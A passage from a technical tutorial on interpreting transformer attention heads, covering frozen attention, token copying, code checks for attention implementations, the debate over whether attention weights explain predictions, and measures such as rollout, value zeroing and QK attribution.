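Because the two factors act on different indices, we can apply them in either order. Mixing the tokens first gives token 3 the vector 0.768·z1 + 0.187·z2 + 0.045·z3 = (0.768, 0.232, 0.045), and multiplying that by W_OV gives (0.384, 0, 0.792) again. The two factors also have far fewer entries than their full product. For a text of 1,000 tokens in GPT-2, A ⊗ W_OV would have about 590 billion entries, each the product of one of the million weights in A and one of the 589,824 entries in W_OV.

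Two query tokens that put the same weight on token 1 therefore receive exactly the same vector from it. The query affects only the weight, which scales the vector that the OV matrix produces from token 1.

Elhage and colleagues also use this form to relate attention to convolution, the operation behind many image-recognition networks. A convolution has one weight matrix for each relative position, such as "one step back". It can be written as a sum of terms A ⊗ W, where each pattern A points a fixed distance back. Attention replaces these fixed patterns with ones that the head computes from the text.

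### Frozen attention

The attention pattern A depends on the head's input Z through the queries and keys, so A ⊗ W_OV is not a fixed linear map. Freezing attention removes that dependence. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record every head's attention pattern and then to compute with the recorded patterns regardless of the input. With A constant, the head's output A Z W_OV is linear in Z.

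With frozen weights, doubling the input doubles token 3's result from (0.384, 0.792) to (0.768, 1.584). The ordinary head instead returns (0.997, 0.028) for the doubled input, because its weight on token 1 rises to 0.997 and token 2 contributes almost nothing.

Linearity lets us split a head's output exactly by source token, by feature, or by which earlier layer wrote the part of Z that the head read. In a model made only of attention layers, freezing every attention pattern and the scaling inside layer normalisation makes the logits (the scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities) linear in the input tokens. An ordinary transformer also has MLP layers with nonlinear activation functions, so freezing makes only its attention layers linear.

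Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to measure how much a two-layer model relies on V-composition, where one head passes on what another has fetched. The paths through two heads exist only in the expanded formula, so there is no single array to delete. Their procedure instead runs the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place, and record the loss. Every head now reads only the token embeddings, and the loss is that of a model with no attention at all.
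3. Run it with the saved patterns again, and have each head add the output saved in step 2 while saving its new one. The loss now includes the heads acting singly. The new outputs include paths through two heads.
4. Repeat. Each round lets in paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one round to the next measures how much the longer paths contribute. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads contributed little in their two-layer model, but expected them to matter more in larger models, where the number of head pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. The test can't detect Q- or K-composition because the frozen attention patterns already include their effects.

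Frozen attention takes the pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. Suppose token 2 also had feature 3, so that its vector was (0, 1, 1). Its value would change from (0, 4) to (0, 1), and a frozen calculation would give token 3 the result (0.384, 0.232). But token 2's key would also change, from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which would lower its weight from 0.187 to 0.053 and make the real result (0.447, 0.106). The frozen calculation accounts for most of the drop in the second entry but none of the rise in the first.

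### Token copying in one-layer models

The OV matrix is as hard to read in a real model as the QK matrix, and Elhage and colleagues solved the problem in the same way in 2021, by translating it into tokens. They studied small models with no MLP layers, mostly with 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at token t are

`x_t W_E W_U + Σ_n Σ_p A_n(t,p) · x_p W_E W_OV,n W_U`

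Here x_t is a vector with a 1 at token t's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. W_E is the embedding matrix, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns a residual-stream vector into one logit for each vocabulary token. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each head adds a table, W_E W_OV W_U, with an entry for each pair of source token a and next token c. The entry is the amount that token a raises the logit of token c when the head's attention weight on token a is 1.

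In most heads this table raised the logit of the source token itself. Such a head copies tokens, because attending to an earlier token makes the model more likely to produce it again. These tables are too large to read in full, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would identify a copying head, and they based it on the signs of the eigenvalues. If some mixture of tokens x satisfies xM = λx for a head's table M, then attending to that mixture adds λx to the logits. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that attending to a mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The calculation takes little compute, because the nonzero eigenvalues of the full table W_E W_V W_O W_U are the same as those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_O W_U W_E W_V.

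By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying, which matched what they saw when they inspected the tables directly. The induction heads in their two-layer model also stood out for their strongly positive eigenvalues, both in the OV table and in the part of the scores that matches tokens.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying without being proof. Take a made-up vocabulary of two tokens:

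| Source token | Effect on the logit of A | Effect on the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to B lowers B's logit. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this and found that copying is hard to define. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms without repeating any word.

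### Skip-trigrams and "keep … in bay"

Together, a head's QK and OV tables describe patterns of three tokens, made up of a source token and, after any amount of other text, the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram. They found, for example, "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The QK table gives a high score to the pair "K" and "Israel", and the OV table gives "Israel" a positive effect on the logit of "nes".

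Splitting a relation between three tokens into two tables causes errors. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". Suppose, to pick some numbers, that "in" puts a weight of 0.6 on "keep", "at" puts 0.5 on it, and at full weight "keep" adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to the logit of "bay". The head then adds:

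| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| keep … at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the real phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and after "at" it raises "mind" more than "bay". Different numbers wouldn't fix this, because the rows for "in" and "at" are always multiples of each other. The OV table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head can't raise "mind" only after "in".

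Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the tables of their one-layer models. They thought the model probably still benefits overall, since the gain from predicting both real phrases outweighs the harm from two unlikely wrong ones, but they did not measure that harm. Other parts of the model can reduce the errors. The first term in the logit formula can make "bay" less likely after "in", though it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head can learn its own pair of tables. In a model with MLP layers, the MLP after the attention layer receives the current token and the fetched information in the same vector, so it can learn that a word fits only one of the two.

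These results describe models far simpler than today's, and Elhage and colleagues were modest about how well they understood even those. They compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the mechanism is clear but nobody can hold all the entries in their head.

### The whole head in code

Barbiero's listing for Steerling-8B contains every step of a head. With the letters made consistent and the scaling, mask and softmax merged into one line, it becomes:

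```
q = einsum('te,ed->td', Z, W_Q)
k = einsum('pe,ed->pd', Z, W_K)
v = einsum('pe,ed->pd', Z, W_V)
S = einsum('td,pd->tp', q, k)
A = softmax(S / sqrt(d) + M, dim=-1)
r = einsum('tp,pd->td', A, v)
h = einsum('td,de->te', r, W_O)
Z = Z + h
```

Barbiero leaves out the other heads and the batch (several texts processed together), since neither changes the contractions. The original also applies dropout before the addition, which sets random entries to zero during training. Code for a particular model may need extra lines for rotary encoding, normalised queries and keys, or biases.

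A wrong letter in one of these strings often produces an array of the right shape, so it pays to test the numbers. Three checks find most mistakes:

```
(A.sum(-1) - 1).abs().max() < 1e-5
A[M < 0].max() == 0
(h - h_recorded).abs().max() < 1e-4
```

The first check is that each row of the attention pattern sums to one, which fails if softmax ran over t instead of p. The second is that masked tokens get no weight. The third compares the output with the model's own output on the same text. The recorded output is normally that of the whole layer, so the comparison requires summing over all heads and adding the output bias if there is one. The tolerances suit 32-bit numbers, and lower precision needs looser ones.

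Here is what five common mistakes do to the result for token 3:

| Mistake | Token 3's result | Sum of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.384, 0.792) | 1 |
| Softmax over t instead of p | (0.424, 3.679) | 2.518 |
| No division by √d | (0.433, 0.485) | 1 |
| Values with the index t instead of p | (0, 1) | 1 |
| W_Q and W_K swapped | (0.167, 1.667) | 1 |
| Mask of ones and zeros added to the scores | (0.384, 0.792) | 1 |

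The row sums catch only the first mistake, and the comparison with the recorded output catches the first four. The fifth doesn't show at token 3, because a mask of ones and zeros adds 1 to every score in the last row, which leaves the softmax weights there unchanged. But token 2 now puts a weight of 0.083 on token 3, so the comparison has to cover every token. The second check catches this mistake directly. It is common enough that the Transformers library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, warns against it.

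In a true-or-false mask for PyTorch's attention function, True marks a token that takes part, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled dot product attention*, but in the library's ready-made attention layer, True marks a token to ignore. The function also applies dropout whenever its dropout setting is above zero, even outside training, so the setting has to be zero in a test run.

The number of tokens in the test text should differ from both the head width and the residual-stream width, so that mixing up a token index and a feature index raises an error.

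### Getting the weights out of fast software

The first two checks require A, which most software that runs large models never stores. For speed, this software uses fused kernels, which compute the scores, softmax and weighted sum in one operation. FlashAttention, the best known, processes the scores in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory, keeping the running sums and discarding the weights. A layer with 12 heads processing 10,000 tokens would otherwise need to store 1.2 billion weights, or 4.8 gigabytes in 32-bit format.

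PyTorch's fast function therefore returns only the result array. An early private version could also return the weights, but PyTorch's *Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl* described this as extra overhead with FlashAttention. The developers removed the option before the function became public in PyTorch 2.0 because the function was mainly meant to give users easy access to fused kernels, according to PyTorch's *Update SDPA API and make function Public*.

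There are several ways to obtain the weights:

- **PyTorch's attention layer.** According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, the layer returns weights when `need_weights=True`, the default, and uses the fast function when it is False. By default it averages the weights over all heads. The average still has rows that sum to one, so the first check won't reveal it. Setting `average_attn_weights=False` gives one pattern per head.
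- **The Transformers library.** Loading a model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the basic version, which builds the full matrix. With `output_attentions=True`, the model then returns one array per layer, indexed by text, head, query token and source token. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* specifies that these are the weights after softmax.
- **Recomputing them.** We can record the queries and keys as they enter the fast function, after any rotation or normalisation, and apply the scoring and softmax lines ourselves.
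- **Passing the identity matrix as the values.** The function returns A times the value array, so with the identity matrix it returns A. For token 3 the sum becomes 0.768·(1, 0, 0) + 0.187·(0, 1, 0) + 0.045·(0, 0, 1). Fused kernels restrict the inputs they accept, so this may need the slower version.

For long texts, the attention weights cannot be recovered from a head's output. A GPT-2 head returns 64 numbers for each token, but in a text of 1,000 tokens each row has up to 1,000 unknown weights, so many different sets of weights would give the same output.

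Anyone who writes a custom attention function for the Transformers library, for example to save the weights, has to register a mask function under the same name. Hugging Face warns that otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may attend to later tokens without any error message. The rows of weights would still sum to one, so only the second check or the comparison with the recorded output would show the problem.

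OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned sink in each head. The sink's score has to be included with the other scores before softmax, so Hugging Face's *gpt oss* rules out PyTorch's fast function for this model. The weights on the real tokens in a row should therefore sum to less than one, and a recomputation that leaves out the sink's score would make all of them too large.

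## Judging whether a large weight means that a token mattered

A token with a large weight may still contribute less than others, because its contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. In the example, token 3 puts a weight of 0.768 on token 1 and 0.187 on token 2. But token 1's value, (0.5, 0), is much shorter than token 2's, (0, 4). After weighting, token 2 contributes a vector of length 0.75, nearly twice the 0.38 that token 1 contributes.

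Papers and software often show attention weights as a heatmap over the text, and readers tend to take the darkest words as the reasons for the model's answer. Weights are easy to plot because the model already computes one for each pair of tokens. Better measures take more work, because they combine the weight with the value or change something inside the model and run it again. Different measures can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, so it helps to know what each one measures.

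### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a debate about these heatmaps. In most of the paper's models, none of which were transformers, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of those vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions.

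"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. It ranked the words of each text by weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was about 0.44 between the weights and the gradients, and 0.34 between the weights and the effect of leaving words out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ between the weights and the gradients was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

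Much of the disagreement between the attention weights and the gradients came from the recurrent network. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.67 on film reviews and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on the sports posts. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight on one word's vector is partly a weight on the words around it.

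They also argued that very different weights should give different predictions. To test this, they kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the weights furthest from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights within this limit. For one scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the new ones highlighted words such as "was", and the model classified the review as negative with the same confidence. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Diabetes was an exception, because changing the weights did change the output when the model had detected the diagnosis, probably because a few words in the notes give it away.

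In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that sorted texts into five or ten classes. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one (which has the same effect as masking) and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases the predicted class stayed the same, even in models that attended over ten or fewer sentences.

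They then removed items one by one, in order of weight or in order of gradient, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with a network that mixed context into the word vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. In models without such a network, weights did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the pattern Jain and Wallace found.

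Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search for alternative weights was too unconstrained. A film review in the data has 179 words on average and a two-way classifier outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights can produce the same output. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text, ignoring the part of the model that computes the weights, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternatives they found.

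Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while using weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as in the text-by-text search. On film reviews, a model whose weights were far from the original ones had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

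To find out whether the original weights carried any information, they handed them to a much simpler model, which looks at each word without its context. They compared four sets of weights:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
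| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the simple model most on three of the four tasks, and the weights from the model trained to produce different weights mostly made it worse. So the original weights picked out words that matter for the task. The anaemia result is less informative, because the two models' weights were closer to each other on that task.

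The simplest check in "Attention is not not Explanation" was to replace the original model's learned weights with equal ones. This lowered the F1 score by 0.069 on the diabetes task but by only 0.004 and 0.008 on the two news tasks, which the paper then dropped from its study. If a model does just as well with equal weights, its learned weights can't explain much.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own parameters, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternatives exist. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what produced the output. Attention weights can be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one, and the experiments in this dispute give no reason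 to assume that they are faithful.

The mixing problem is worse in a transformer because a token's vector takes in information from other tokens at every layer. In a late layer, a weight on a position may have little to do with the token there, as with the word "a" in the text about Zambia.

### Different weights with the same output

As the previous section showed, a head's output doesn't determine its weights in a long text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this remains true even if the alternative weights have to be positive and sum to one, as softmax weights do:

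1. Keeping the d entries of a query token's result the same imposes d equations on its n weights. Keeping their sum at one adds another.
2. If n is greater than d + 1, there is at least one direction in which the weights can change without affecting the result.
3. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in that direction keeps them positive.

BERT and GPT-2 heads have 64 dimensions, so in any text of 66 tokens or more, different sets of weights can give the same result. In the example, d is 2 and token 3 has three sources. Its three weights must satisfy three equations, one for each dimension and one requiring the weights to sum to 1, so only one set of weights gives the result.

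Now insert a fourth token, x, just before token 3, with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its value is (0.25, 2), the average of the values of tokens 1 and 2. We can therefore move weight from x to tokens 1 and 2 in equal parts, or the other way, and the result stays at (0.347, 1.124):

| Weights for token 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token x | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed by the head | 0.557 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.033 |
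| All of x's weight moved away | 0.694 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.033 |
| All of token 2's weight moved to x, with as much from token 1 | 0.422 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.033 |

Token 2's weight ranks third in the first row, second in the second and last in the third, where it is zero. The rest of the model receives the same vector in all three cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the head might be unable to produce the other rows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's own scoring step could output them. In the example, it couldn't. The key of x is also the average of the keys of tokens 1 and 2, so for any query, its score is the average of their scores and its weight is the square root of the product of their weights. Only the first row satisfies this. If the keys are fixed, a row of weights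 depends only on the d entries of the query, and the result also has d entries, so the head usually can't change the weights slightly and still get the same result. The proof therefore shows that nobody can work out the weights from the output and the values alone, but it doesn't show that the model could easily have attended elsewhere.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out when the head sums the values and so doesn't affect the result. They tested it on BERT with passages from Wikipedia. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as the texts got longer. BERT's middle layers put large raw weights on a marker that separates two passages, but this peak disappeared in effective attention.

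Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is still a probability distribution. Neither version accounts for the lengths of the value vectors. For the original three tokens, effective attention gives 0.768, 0.186 and 0.047, almost the same as the raw weights, so it still ranks token 1 far above token 2.

### Weight times the length of the value

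Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector that each source token contributes:

`contribution(t,p) = A(t,p) · ‖z_p W_OV‖`

This is where the figures of 0.38 and 0.75 at the start of the section come from. One line of code computes it for every pair of tokens:

`n = A * einsum('pd,de->pe', v, W_O).norm(dim=-1)`

We have to measure the length after applying W_O. If we multiplied all values by 10 and divided W_O by 10, the head would write the same vectors, but every value would be ten times as long. For a whole layer, we have to add each source token's contributions across all heads before measuring the length, since they can partly cancel.

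Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators, full stops and commas received large weights but had short value vectors, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06, or almost none, for ordinary words.

For ordinary words, the correction is usually smaller than in the example, where one value is eight times as long as another. In the average BERT head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, though in the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through their values. Rarer words tended to contribute longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's weight was nearly unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

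They also tested the measure against human judgement, using a German-to-English translation model. People had marked which German and English words correspond, and they predicted these pairs from the model's attention between the two sentences. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions. Two dedicated word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

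Those figures come from matching each German word to the English word the model was reading at that step. When each German word was matched instead to the word the model was about to produce, the best layer had an error rate of 41.4% using contributions. Picking the layer with the largest contributions gave an error rate of 25.0% with the first kind of matching but 83.0% with the second, so large contributions are not a reliable guide to which layer to look at.

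Length can also mislead in other ways, since long contributions can cancel each other and a long vector has no effect if no later layer uses its direction. Still, length improves on the weight alone and takes little extra computation. Luger and colleagues used it to choose which token pairs to examine when looking for distinct behaviours within one head.

### Attention rollout: following weights through the layers

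A weight in layer 10 refers to a position whose vector already mixes many tokens. To trace it back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiply the attention patterns of successive layers. They first average the patterns over the heads and mix in the identity matrix I, to account for what each token keeps of its own vector:

`Â_l = 0.5 · A_l + 0.5 · I`

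`R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1`

R(t,p) is the share of token t's final vector that the method credits to input token p. If two layers in a row had the example's attention pattern, token 3's rollout shares would be 0.608 for token 1, 0.119 for token 2 and 0.273 for itself. Its share for itself is much higher than its attention weight on itself, 0.045, because half of its vector stays in place at each layer.

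Their second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from an input token to the final vector. It is much slower than rollout on long texts, because the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

They tested both on a small six-layer transformer without a causal mask. The task was to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets …", and the model was right 96% of the time. As a reference, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They call this blank-out. These are the rank correlations with blank-out:

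| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw weights did best in layer 1, but from layer 2 on they were a poor guide, and rollout and flow did much better. That advantage nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, on a sentiment task. The reference there was gradients, and the last layer's correlations with them were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

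Rollout counts a head's output and the token's own vector equally, whatever their lengths. In the example, the head's output has length 0.88 and the token's own vector has length 1.41. Rollout also doesn't use the values, so a token with a large weight that contributes almost nothing still gets a large share.

Rollout has a further bias in models with a causal mask, as Abnar and Zuidema point out. Every later token can attend to early tokens, so early tokens accumulate credit simply because of their position. They recommend normalising for this before using rollout on such models, which include nearly all of today's language models.

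### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that covers the whole layer, including the residual connection and the MLP. For a query token t and a source token p, it works like this:

1. Run the layer normally and record the output vector y for token t.
2. Set the value of token p to zero in every head. Leave the queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay the same.
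3. Run the rest of the layer and record the new output vector y′.
4. Compute the score C(t,p) = 1 − cos(y, y′), which is 0 if the direction of the output has not changed.

We keep the weights fixed because deleting the token from the input would also change its query and key, and the attention pattern would no longer be the one we wanted to explain.

Mohebbi and colleagues collected 4,276 sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct form of another, and tested BERT on half of them. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". They hid the verb and examined which words BERT relied on to fill the gap. Since BERT was right 96% of the time, it must have relied on the cue word. Raw attention weights pointed to the cue word less than random numbers did, while value zeroing highlighted it across the layers.

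They also compared each measure with blank-out, after combining the layers by rollout. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT as released and after further training on the task:

| Measure | As released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight × length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. Blank-out is also an imperfect standard, because it gives the model a damaged sentence. Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive record of what happens inside a model to compare against. Later researchers have used value zeroing to compare several clues in one text. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), for example, does this with scores rescaled to sum to one.

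Value zeroing measures only the information a token supplied, given the weights. Masking measures what the head would have done without the token, and the two can disagree completely. Here are all the measures for token 3 in the example, with no layer normalisation or MLP:

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.045 |
| Weight × length | 0.384 | 0.747 | 0.045 |
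| Value zeroing (1 − cosine) | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| Masking (length of the change in the result) | 2.65 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Masking again ranks token 1 first, by a wide margin. Without token 1, softmax raises token 2's weight from 0.187 to 0.804. Token 2 has by far the longest value, so the result jumps from (0.384, 0.792) to (0, 3.41). Token 1 supplied little information, but it kept token 2's contribution small. An attention sink is the extreme case, because its value-zeroing score is near zero but masking it often changes the head's output drastically.

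Value zeroing can also miss information that occurs twice. If two tokens carry the same fact and the head attends to both, removing either one may barely change the answer. Serrano and Smith suspected that something similar explained why so many single removals left the predicted class unchanged. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

### Weights and interventions in recent language models

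In large language models, researchers have mostly compared weights with interventions on particular behaviours. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a model sometimes uses a word right after an instruction not to use it. In the cases with the strongest pressure to say the word, the average weights on the instruction were nearly the same whether the model obeyed or not, so these averages don't explain the failures. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes, and the average weight on the forbidden word inside the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

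These are averages over all heads in a layer and then over layers. A few decisive heads could behave very differently in the two cases without changing the average much. So total attention to an instruction doesn't predict whether the model will follow it, but the weights of particular heads still might. Even for particular heads, though, weights can be a poor guide. In the gate heads that Zou and colleagues studied, changes in the values mattered more.

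In other cases, weights and interventions agree. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and a small set of heads carries the name from the first "Sally" to the end of the text. When the researchers removed what those heads were matching on, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is a favourable case for attention weights, because the heads move one piece of information from one token and the answer is a copy of that token.

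An intervention on attention weights needs a check that the weights changed. Otherwise, unchanged behaviour could mean either that the weights don't matter or that the intervention did nothing. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) includes this check for GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models and OPT-1.3B. It first verifies that 16 to 24% of the attention has shifted to other tokens, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

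### When later heads compensate

Even a correct intervention on a head can underestimate its contribution, because later heads can change their output in response. Suppose a head attends to "Sally" and adds 3 to the logit of "Sally". A later head, whose query depends on the first head's output, attends to the start token and adds nothing. If we switch off the first head, the later head's query changes, so it attends to "Sally" and adds 2. The logit falls by only 1, although the first head contributed 3 in the original run.

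Freezing the later head's attention pattern prevents this, because the head keeps attending to the start token and the logit falls by the full 3.

Kamath and colleagues ran into this in the Aunt Sally experiment. To change the model's answer, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many had the same effect. They suspect the hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token after an earlier head has stopped, but they left a detailed study for future work. Their comparison shows that the changes in the other heads' patterns worked against the intervention on balance, but not which heads compensated or whether they do so on other prompts.

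Freezing the patterns doesn't remove all compensation, because MLP layers can still respond to the missing information and frozen heads still pass on values that have changed. It also puts the model in a state that would never occur in normal use. The test without freezing shows how the model would behave if the head were missing, which is useful to someone who wants to delete it, while the test with freezing gives a better estimate of how much the head contributed to the original answer. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token and switching it off changes nothing, it's worth repeating the test with the other patterns frozen before concluding that the head contributed nothing.

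## Explaining a score by pairs of features

To explain why a head gave a token its weight, we have to look at the score, which the QK matrix lets us split into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query token and one from the source token. Kamath and colleagues call this method QK attribution and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Value zeroing and similar tests don't explain why the head assigned that weight.

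### Multiplying out the score

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild residual-stream vectors from a few directions out of a large dictionary. For token t it gives

`z_t = Σ_i a_i(t) f_i + b + ε_t`

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i(t) is how active the feature is at token t, which is 0 for most features. The bias b is the same vector for every token, and the error ε_t is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The derivation is short:

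1. Write z_p in the same way and put both sums into S(t,p) = z_t W_QK z_p^T.
2. Multiply out. Each side has three parts (features, bias and error), so there are nine groups of terms.
3. One group contains only features: `Σ_i Σ_j a_i(t) a_j(p) · f_i W_QK f_j^T`. The other eight involve the bias or the error on at least one side.

The nine groups include every term, so they add up to the score before division by √d. If the model applies layer normalisation before the head, the feature directions must first go through a linearised version of it.

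One line of code computes the feature group as a table of pairs:

`C = einsum('i,id,jd,j->ij', a_t, F @ W_Q, F @ W_K, a_p)`

F has one row per feature. Row i of F W_Q shows how feature i changes the query of a token that has it, and row i of F W_K shows how it changes the key. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses these two products, computed with the normalisation included, to study features without running the model on any text. The dictionary in Anthropic's HeadVis tool has 10 million features, so the full table of feature pairs would have 10¹⁴ entries, but only pairs of features active on the two tokens contribute to the score.

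The example head needs no autoencoder, because its features are the three coordinates, with no bias and no error. These are the pairs for token 3, which has features 2 and 3:

| Token 3's query-side feature | Token 1, feature 1 | Token 2, feature 2 | Token 3, feature 2 | Token 3, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Token 3's score with token 1 is 1 + 3 = 4, and three quarters of it comes from the pairing of feature 3 with feature 1. Its score with itself is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, because four interactions cancel. Token 1 also scores 0 with itself, but its query is zero, so no pair contributes anything. Removing feature 3 from token 3's key alone would raise its score with itself from 0 to 2, whereas changing token 1's key would leave its score with itself at 0.

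Software often shortens the table by listing each feature's sum over all its partners. These sums can also hide contributions that cancel. For token 3's score with itself, both query-side features have a sum of 0, while the key-side sums are 2 and −2.

The table explains a score, but the weights depend on differences between scores. Subtracting the second column from the first shows why token 1 gets more weight than token 2. Feature 2 adds 1 to both scores and cancels out, so feature 3 accounts for the whole gap of 2. This agrees with the earlier test in which token 3 used token 2's query. With thousands of source tokens, there is no single column to subtract. Kamath and colleagues can list both the positive and negative terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that determined which tokens got the weight, so they look for them by hand.

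Missing features cause a different problem. If the dictionary lacked feature 3, the autoencoder would describe token 3 as feature 2 plus an error, and the score of 4 would split into 1 from a pair of features and 3 from the error. The parts would still add up to exactly 4, but most of the score would have no label.

Rotary encoding makes the QK matrix depend on the distance between the tokens. With the rotation of 30° per position used earlier, token 3's score with token 1 falls from 4 to 2. The contribution of the pair with query-side feature 2 rises from 1 to 1.37 and becomes the larger one, while that of the pair with query-side feature 3 falls from 3 to 0.63. A list of pairs therefore holds for only one distance. Kamath and colleagues derive the method for attention without rotation and expect the idea to extend to all the common designs.

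### Finding the heads that matter

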